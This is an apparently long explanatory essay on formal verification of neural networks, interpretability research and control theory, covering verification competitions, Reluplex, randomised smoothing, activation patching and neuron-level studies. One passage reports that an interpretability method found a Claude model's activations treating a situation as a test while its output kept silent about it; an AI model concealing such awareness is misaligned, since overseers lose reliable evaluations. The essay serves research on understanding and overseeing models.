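People can also specify that an output stays within a range, or that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. To specify honesty, they would need a formula that determines whether any given answer to any given prompt is honest. The formula would have to settle what is true, what the model had reason to say, and how to treat fiction and jokes. Specifying "does no harm" is at least as difficult, because the harm depends on what people do with the answer.

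Researchers can prove simpler properties related to these goals. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests called safeNLP, whose stated motivations include chatbots that give harmful medical advice or hide that they are machines. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network sorts the results into two classes. For each specification, the test designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all the variants. A tool then had to prove that the small network assigns every point in the box to the right class.

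The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 662. But a proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, the language model that produced the numbers, or any text a chatbot generates afterwards.

### A network small enough to check by hand

This network has two inputs and two units:

output = max(0, x1 - x2) - max(0, x1 + x2 - 1) + 0.1

Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Suppose x1 can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7 and x2 anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and someone wants to prove the output is always positive.

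The cheapest method, interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest value that each part could have:

- x1 - x2 is between 0 and 0.4, and so is the first unit's result.
- x1 + x2 - 1 is between -0.2 and 0.2, so the second unit's result is between 0 and 0.2.
- The output is therefore between 0 - 0.2 + 0.1 = -0.1 and 0.4 - 0 + 0.1 = 0.5.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the output is positive. The first unit gives 0 only when x1 is 0.5, and the second gives 0.2 only when x1 is 0.7, so the two worst cases can't happen together. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes", although they work well in practice.

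Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. Here x1 - x2 is never negative, so the first unit always passes on its input. Only the second unit needs two cases:

1. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, the second unit gives 0. The output is x1 - x2 + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
2. If x1 + x2 is more than 1, the output is (x1 - x2) - (x1 + x2 - 1) + 0.1, which simplifies to 1.1 - 2 × x2. Since x2 is at most 0.5, this is also at least 0.1.

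The minimum is 0.1, so the output is always positive.

Many leading tools start with a method between these two, which bounds the result of each undecided unit between straight lines. When the second unit's input z runs from -0.2 to 0.2, its result is at most (z + 0.2)/2. Substituting this into the formula shows that the output is at least 0.5 × x1 - 1.5 × x2 + 0.5, whose lowest value is 0. This bound is better than -0.1 but doesn't rule out an output of exactly 0, so the tool still has to split the second unit.

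A tool can also split the input ranges. Cutting the range of x1 into four equal pieces raises the interval bound to 0.05 in every piece, which is enough for the proof. This works best with few inputs, because halving every range produces 4 boxes for two inputs and 32 for five, but 2^3072 for the small colour image.

### Reluplex and the growing number of cases

Each undecided ReLU has two cases, so adding one can double the number of combinations. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90.

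Katz and colleagues worked with small neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that prevents collisions between drones and other aircraft. The system had used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to choose its advice. The 45 networks were a possible replacement and took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each had 300 ReLUs and chose between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could rule out a fault between the tested points.

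The researchers' program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It looks for an input that would violate the property and at first lets some units break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these units one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, it had to split only about 10% of the units to resolve all the others.

Reluplex checked 42 networks and proved that none of them ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in certain positions. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the specification had been too strict.

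Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can check this clause:

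y = 1 - max(0, 1 - (A + B + (1 - C)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0, and y is 1. Otherwise y is 0. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the total can reach n. A fast method for checking every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

A tool can always solve the verification problem for a neural network eventually, unlike the halting problem, because the network has a finite number of cases to check. In practice the check may take too long, though a typical network may take less time than the worst case.

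### What the tools could prove by 2026

Thirteen tools from 11 teams took part in the 2026 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams for the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. The table shows some of its results.

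| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Safe advice in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
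| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel value may change by one level | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Two other tools also answered every ACAS Xu question within the limit of about two minutes per question. Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but if the permitted change to the input is small, most units stay in one case throughout and need no splitting. The properties tested can also be very modest. One set of tests concerned indoor photographs taken after the camera had moved about a hundredth of a millimetre.

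Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would keep the correct label under changes of up to two levels. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight levels, labelled 57.2% of the unaltered images correctly, and the tool could certify 35.5%.

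The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype with a bug in its output, gave 955 such answers, and the winner gave one. To catch faulty tools, the organisers included 100 logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks much as in Katz and colleagues' proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, got 14 of them wrong.

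Vibecheck, which came second, gave no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do for ordinary software.

### Attempts on transformers

Language models are harder to verify than most image classifiers because attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) say transformer verification is still at a "very early stage".

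Liu and colleagues improve the bounds on these products. If q and k are both between 0 and 1, then q × k is at most q and also at most k. Earlier work always used the same one of these two bounds. Using whichever is smaller gives a tighter bound, but its graph bends where q equals k, and carrying bends through many layers takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues noticed that the smaller number equals q - max(0, q - k), which contains a ReLU, so existing methods for bounding ReLUs can handle it. They tested this on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including the small language model TinyBERT. The new bounds were clearly more precise for most of the 1,400 tasks.

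*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to show that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. GPT-2 is an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The method multiplies an estimated bound by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This was better than the result with a factor of 1.5, but the share of cases certified for changes of one size fell from 54% to 40%. Because the researchers chose the factor by searching for failures, the result is closer to thorough testing than to proof.

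High scores also need checking. In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. But the winner's developers had proposed this set of tests and left out images for which they could find a counterexample, so even a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have scored well. ACT gave ten wrong answers in other tests, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score on this one.

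### Proofs about exact numbers and computers that round

Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its calculations. If the exact minimum in the earlier example were 0.000000001 instead of 0.1, the proof that the output is positive would still be correct, but rounding could make the running network return 0 or a negative number.

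The order of additions can change with the batch size and the chip, so one set of weights can produce several slightly different functions. A proof covers them all if its margin is larger than the largest possible rounding error. Batch-invariant kernels reduce the number of functions the proof has to cover.

The verification tool may also round. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

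Rounding also made the competition's results hard to judge. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that verdicts very close to the boundary still depend on numerical details.

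### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large for case splitting. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its central result in 2019. To classify an image, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on each one, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

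Suppose that the network labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "cat", and that p is more than one half. If someone changes the image by a straight-line distance d, the share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. "Cat" therefore keeps its majority as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The reason is that a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that few votes can change, whatever the network does inside.

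The software has to estimate p from a sample. If the network labels all of 1,000 copies "cat", then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, because 0.9931^1000 is about 0.001. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so with σ = 0.25 the guarantee covers a distance of about 0.62, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Within that distance, all 3,072 numbers in a small image can each change by nearly three brightness levels. If the network labeled all of 10,000 copies "cat", the distance would be about 0.80.

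The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the original network, and there is up to a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate. The method needs many runs per image, and the noise makes images harder to recognise. But it only requires running the network, not analysing its weights, so in this case adding randomness makes a system's behaviour easier to guarantee.

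### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go much further and prove limits on the harm that an AI system can do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a programme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. Developers would have to provide such a guarantee for systems above some level of risk or capability.

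A proof can be about a system's actions instead of its weights. Suppose a neural network proposes insulin doses. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 1 to 3 mmol/L, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay at 4 or above. If a sensor reads 9 and may be off by up to 0.5, the true level is at least 8.5. A dose of u units then leaves blood sugar at 8.5 - 3u or higher, which is at least 4 for any dose up to 1.5 units. The verifier can approve those doses and block larger ones without anyone understanding why the network proposed them.

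The guarantee can also be a limit on a probability. If the model gives at most a one in a million chance that a dose lowers blood sugar by more than 3 per unit, a patient who takes ten doses a day has at most a 0.37% chance of this happening at least once in a year.

Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for building the world model. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the insulin example, exercise might make each unit lower blood sugar by 4, so the approved dose of 1.5 units could take the patient from 8.5 to 2.5 even though the proof contains no mistake.

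Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one proposal that depends on modelling biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace other work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only such software would lose out to those who built general AI systems.

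Max Tegmark is more optimistic in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a small network to add numbers, automatically turned what it had learned into Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. He concludes that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The experiment is a neat way to get a verifiable program out of a network, but addition has a short and complete specification, which honesty lacks.

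Controllers for machines are a more realistic test of the programme. In one set of tests in the 2026 competition, tools had to prove that a neural network would steer a simulated drone back to a stable state, or find a case where it would not. The two best tools settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The simulated drone was also a small neural network, trained to approximate the equations of flight, so the proofs would apply to a real drone only if someone also showed that the approximation was close enough.

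Supporters also reply that formal methods are rare because they have taken so much work, and that AI will change this. The proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 for Signal and for 123 software libraries are good evidence for their view. But making proofs easier to write doesn't provide the facts about the world that they depend on. In the insulin example, the range of 1 to 3 would still have to come from measurements on patients.

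## Reading the inside of a fixed neural network

A proof can establish how a network behaves without explaining why. To find out why, researchers have to look inside it. The weights of a deployed network are fixed, and software can record every activation, the value that each unit produces as the network turns text into scores. But the recording doesn't show what these values mean or which of them matter. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has about 1.3 million neurons, the units in the layers between its attention steps, so reading a 1,000-token text produces about 1.3 billion neuron activations.

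### A chip whose design people already knew

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much complete access to a system's internals helps in understanding it. They chose the 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a slightly different version, in Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A deterministic simulation of the chip could then give the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

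Jonas and Kording simulated a chip starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the results with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They wanted to see whether these methods would recover the design that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then does arithmetic or moves data between small stores called registers.

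| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stopped all three games, 1,565 had no effect, and some others stopped only one game | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The five examples shown are not directly related to brightness |
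| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | Each affects the other |
| Summarising all the transistors in six signals | Signals matching the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing | Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

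Removing transistors revealed so little because starting a game involves many operations. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong may belong to a circuit that adds numbers. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have worked better if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Suppose a fault blocks the carry from the lowest binary digit. The chip still gets 3 for 2 + 1, but it gets 0 for 1 + 1. Someone who can choose the sums will soon suspect the carry, which they would have no reason to do if they saw only whether a game starts.

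The chip's design also has several levels. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the arithmetic unit. Most of the methods were attempts to relate single transistors or whole regions directly to the game, but engineers explain the chip mainly through the levels in between.

Jonas and Kording used standard methods on a narrow range of behaviour, so their result doesn't prove that people can't work out a deterministic machine from the inside. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules, as the chip can. The same doubt applies to a trained network, which no engineer divided into modules. Still, Jonas and Kording had complete data, could repeat each run exactly and could change any part, and this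 was not enough for them to work out the chip.

Some methods also find structure where there is none. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many places without allowing for chance matches. If each of 10,000 units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, about ten will match. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem. They can produce plausible explanations of an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Trying a method on such a network first is an easy way to catch this.

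### Whether labels make a system readable

The parts of MYCIN and other rule-based systems have names, but John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that such names don't settle what the parts mean. His example is a small causal model in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the model easy to read, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same code could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects work the next day. If random strings replace the labels, the model gives the same results but looks much less clear.

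Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. Finding a neuron that reliably responds to trees makes such a connection, but naming a variable "tree" does not until someone checks that the variable really tracks trees. Relying on labels can be dangerous, as in the NATS failure, where the software treated two places as one because both were labelled DVL.

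People can trace a hand-built system's answer back step by step. In a decision tree, they can see which branch the program took at each point, and the engineers who built the tree decided how each label relates to the input. This helps explain a single decision, but the advantage shrinks as the tree grows, because a tree large enough to imitate a chatbot would have far too many branches for anyone to predict its answers to new questions. Labels can also stop matching their intended meanings, as often happens in ordinary software.

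Another reply, from a review published with Wentworth's essay, is that a model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but neither is readable when the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Wentworth's own example supports the reviewer. Five labels can go on five nodes in 120 ways, but someone who knows the labels and can see the arrows has only two possibilities left, because only rain and the sprinkler could swap places. A few observations of the weather would be enough to tell which is right.

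The title of Wentworth's essay is therefore too strong for small models. It is more convincing for systems of equal ability. A causal model that could do what a chatbot does would probably also need billions of parts, and software would have to create most of them from data, so nobody would have labelled those parts either.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn takes this further in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, which argues that the large grids of numbers in neural networks may be the most readable route to general intelligence. The argument has three parts:

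1. Every generally intelligent system that people know of, including the brain, consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Decades of work on other designs have not produced one.
2. Among such systems, matrices on a digital computer are the easiest to study. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of a single connection is hard. Anyone with a copy of a digital network can read all its weights.
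3. The remaining difficulty comes from the subject matter. Any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent much of what people write about, so it would be complicated whatever its form.

The second part is hard to dispute, and digital, repeatable execution helps most there. The first is an inference from past failures that no alternative exists, which 1a3orn admits is not a proof. The third is a prediction that nobody can test until someone builds a rival of equal ability. Even if all three are right, they show only that the alternatives would be no easier to understand, and 1a3orn accepts that this doesn't make the matrices any easier.

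### How activation patching finds the parts that matter

A recording shows which activations occurred, but not which ones affected the answer. Researchers can test this by copying activations from one run into another, a technique called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

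1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris".
2. Choose which activations to test, such as the output of one layer of neurons.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. See how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have changed.
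6. Repeat this for the other layers.

Suppose that "Rome" normally scores 4 points more than "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt and 4 points less on the Louvre prompt. If patching layer 5 changes the lead from 4 to -2, it has closed 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 75%. If patching layer 20 changes the lead only to 3.9, that layer's neurons contribute little to this difference.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would help locate where the model represents the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" would help locate where it selects the kind of fact to recall. The experiment can't reveal how the model handles anything the two prompts have in common. Patching is much more precise than removing a transistor and checking whether a game starts, because the two runs can differ in a single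 fact.

Patching in one direction can still miss important parts. Suppose a model gives the right answer only if parts A and B both work. Restoring A alone in a run where both have failed does nothing, so A looks unimportant, but breaking A in a working run reveals its role. If either part is enough by itself, restoring A fixes the answer, but breaking A changes nothing because B still works.

Some models have backups of this second kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a study in which researchers disabled one part of a model and other parts made up for about 70% of its effect. As a result, the disabled part appeared less than a third as important as it was.

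Patching depends on a repeatable forward pass because it compares runs. If the scores for the same prompt changed by several points each time, researchers couldn't tell whether the patch had caused a change. Small rounding differences matter less. If changing the batch size moves the lead by 0.01, a patch that moves it by 6 has clearly had an effect, but one that moves it by 0.01 may have done nothing. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the batch size and hardware the same. They don't need greedy decoding, because they read the scores before the software chooses a token.

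The technique is still in use. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes experiments on how models handle replaced or misspelled words. The researchers restored the activations at the damaged positions in one run and at all the other positions in another, then compared the effects. They excluded prompts whose number of tokens changed with the damage, because the positions would no longer match those in the original prompt.

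A model's broad behaviour is harder to test than its prediction of a single word. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that changing an instruction may change the whole task, and that the score of one token may not show whether a model is following instructions. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a result applies only to the kind of prompt used in the experiment. For example, finding where a model retrieves the locations of landmarks does not show how it retrieves anything else.

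### A small network that people explained almost completely

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added two numbers modulo 113, which means it gave the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120 and the answer is 7.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles around a circle. It calculated the sine and cosine of each input's angle and combined them with a rule from school trigonometry:

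cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y - sin x × sin y

This gave it the angle of the sum without ordinary addition. It then scored every possible answer c by, in effect, calculating

cos(2πk(a + b - c)/113)

where a and b are the inputs and k is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as a number runs from 0 to 113. The score is 1 when c is the correct answer. With k = 1, the wrong answer 8 in the example scores 0.998, which is almost as high as the correct answer, 7. With k = 41, it scores -0.65. The network added the scores for five values of k, so the correct answer stood out clearly.

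The researchers found this pattern in the weights and activations and then tested it. Removing any of the five components made the network's answers worse, but removing the rest of the output did not. This is a full explanation in the sense used here, because it predicts the answer to every new sum and what would go wrong if a part failed. But it applies only to this network, and other researchers later found that networks with a slightly different design could learn another method for the same task.

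In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a method called circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, made up of features that often corresponded to recognisable concepts, and graphed how these features influenced one another on a single prompt. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path in the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

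Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those graphs showed only part of the mechanism. The researchers chose the prompts, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the method would work on ordinary conversations.

### Why researchers had given up on single neurons

Anthropic built a substitute because many researchers thought neurons could not be interpreted. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

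In 2026, several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace circuits directly.

In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the early evidence for superposition and now argues that he and others misread it. When they first studied the image classifier InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

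For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted positive and negative activations separately, because a neuron can have a different function for each. In preliminary audits, about 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many halves that seemed to respond to a mixture of things had developed from a single concept. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

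In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and different standards, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of progress. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and making the output less random played no part in it.

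Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on the auditor's threshold for counting an activation. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who counts weak activations may find several functions in a neuron where another auditor finds one.

### How well descriptions predict a neuron

A better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and write short descriptions of them. A second model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

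That test is easier than it sounds. If a neuron fires strongly in only 1 of every 1,000 ordinary passages, and the judge has the same error rate on both kinds of passage, the judge will probably spot that one passage but will also wrongly pick about 50 others.

Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test. They switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced its activations with values simulated from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that their method could have repaired. The descriptions therefore contain information about what the neurons do, but they miss more than a quarter of the effect measured this way. They also report that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

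In another experiment, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations at each step and setting the rest to zero raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. This suggests that someone explaining an answer can ignore most of the neurons.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this holds across 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each model had to keep for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons. At one per second, reading the descriptions of the neurons needed for a single token would take about 79 hours.

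The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% left out a set of neurons that the model uses for every token. Including them raises the figure to about 18% of the model's active neurons. These counts are probably too high for many practical questions, because most of those neurons are needed only to get everything about the next token right, and a researcher may just want to know why the model chose "Rome" over "Paris". The counts still show that larger models don't become easier to read just because they use a smaller share of their neurons.

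### What neurons add to the model's state

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what each neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. A neuron multiplies its activation by its own fixed list of thousands of numbers and adds the result to the model's running state for that token. With a two-number list of (0.2, -0.5), for example, an activation of 3 would add (0.6, -1.5), and an activation of -1 would add (-0.2, 0.5).

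One neuron in a Llama model fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but their answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. Its function is therefore easier to see from its effect on the output than from the inputs that activate it.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, and they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons chosen this way usually detect harmful text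 less well than trained classifiers but better than a keyword search.

To read the outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish these from a much larger volume of automatic processing. In a passage quoted by Viswanath, another interpretability researcher, they say the J-lens captures less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. A low rate of mixed concepts among the outputs the lens can read is therefore weak evidence about the outputs it can't.

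Another Anthropic method translates an activation, the model's whole state at one point, into a sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put an activation into words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from those words. A closer reconstruction means that the words carried more information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful sentences, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

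### How much of a large model people understand

Cammarata's essay caused wide debate, which newsroomamerica.com (2026) summarises from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

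Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may both be reasonable, because they measure different things. Cammarata counted neurons whose main job an auditor could name, while Hilton was talking about how the whole model works. Understanding the parts can fall far short of understanding the whole. Engineers know what every transistor in the 6502 does, since each is a simple switch, but a complete list of its 3,510 switches wouldn't tell a reader how the chip adds two numbers. A neuron's description is much more informative, because it may name a place or a person, but it still leaves out how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Similarly, XCON's maintainers could read each rule without knowing what the rules would do together. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much such combinations matter.

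## What it takes to control a system

Being able to predict a system exactly is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. To control a system, people need a way to influence the part that matters, observations of the system's state, a good enough model of how it responds, and time to act. Ordinary software can limit which steps and actions are possible for a language model, but it can't make the model's judgements right. Changing the network's internal numbers can alter its behaviour directly, but usually has side effects.

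### A predictable system that nobody can control

Suppose that two numbers, x1 and x2, describe the state of a machine, and an operator chooses a third number, u, at every step. With a dash for the next value, the machine follows these rules:

x1' = 2 × x1

x2' = 0.5 × x2 + u

The machine is deterministic and easy to predict. If x1 starts at 1, it will be 1,024 after ten steps. The operator has complete control over x2. For example, if x2 is 8, setting u to -4 brings it to 0. But x1 depends only on its own previous value, so no choice of u affects it.

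In larger systems an input may act indirectly, through other parts, so engineers need a test for controllability. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, called a system completely controllable if, from any state, some series of inputs can bring it to zero in a finite time. He gave a test for linear systems, in which each next value is a sum of fixed multiples of the present values and the input. *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems* (Żak, 2010) gives a common version. The multipliers of the present values form a grid of numbers, A, and the direct effects of the input form a column, B. In this machine B is (0, 1), because u adds nothing to x1 and its full value to x2. One step later, that effect has become AB, which is (0, 0.5).

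If a system has n numbers and A is invertible, as it is here, the system is controllable exactly when the columns B, AB and so on up to A^(n-1)B include n independent ones. Controlling this machine requires two independent columns, but there is only one, since AB is half of B. Later columns wouldn't help, because their first entry is also 0.

Changing the first rule to x1' = 2 × x1 + x2 makes the machine controllable, because AB is then (1, 0.5), which is not a multiple of B. Starting from x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the operator can set u to -4, which makes x1 = 2 and x2 = -4, and then set u to 2, which brings both to 0.

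The original machine's problem can also go undetected. Gilbert (1963) pointed out that some systems have behaviour that measurements of their outputs can't reveal. If the machine's only gauge shows x2, its readings never depend on x1. An engineer who tried many values of u and recorded every reading would conclude that the machine settles down when left alone, even though x1 keeps doubling. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable.

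### A random system that is easy to control

A second machine has one number, x, and a random disturbance, w, which can be anything from -0.1 to 0.1:

x' = 2x + u + w

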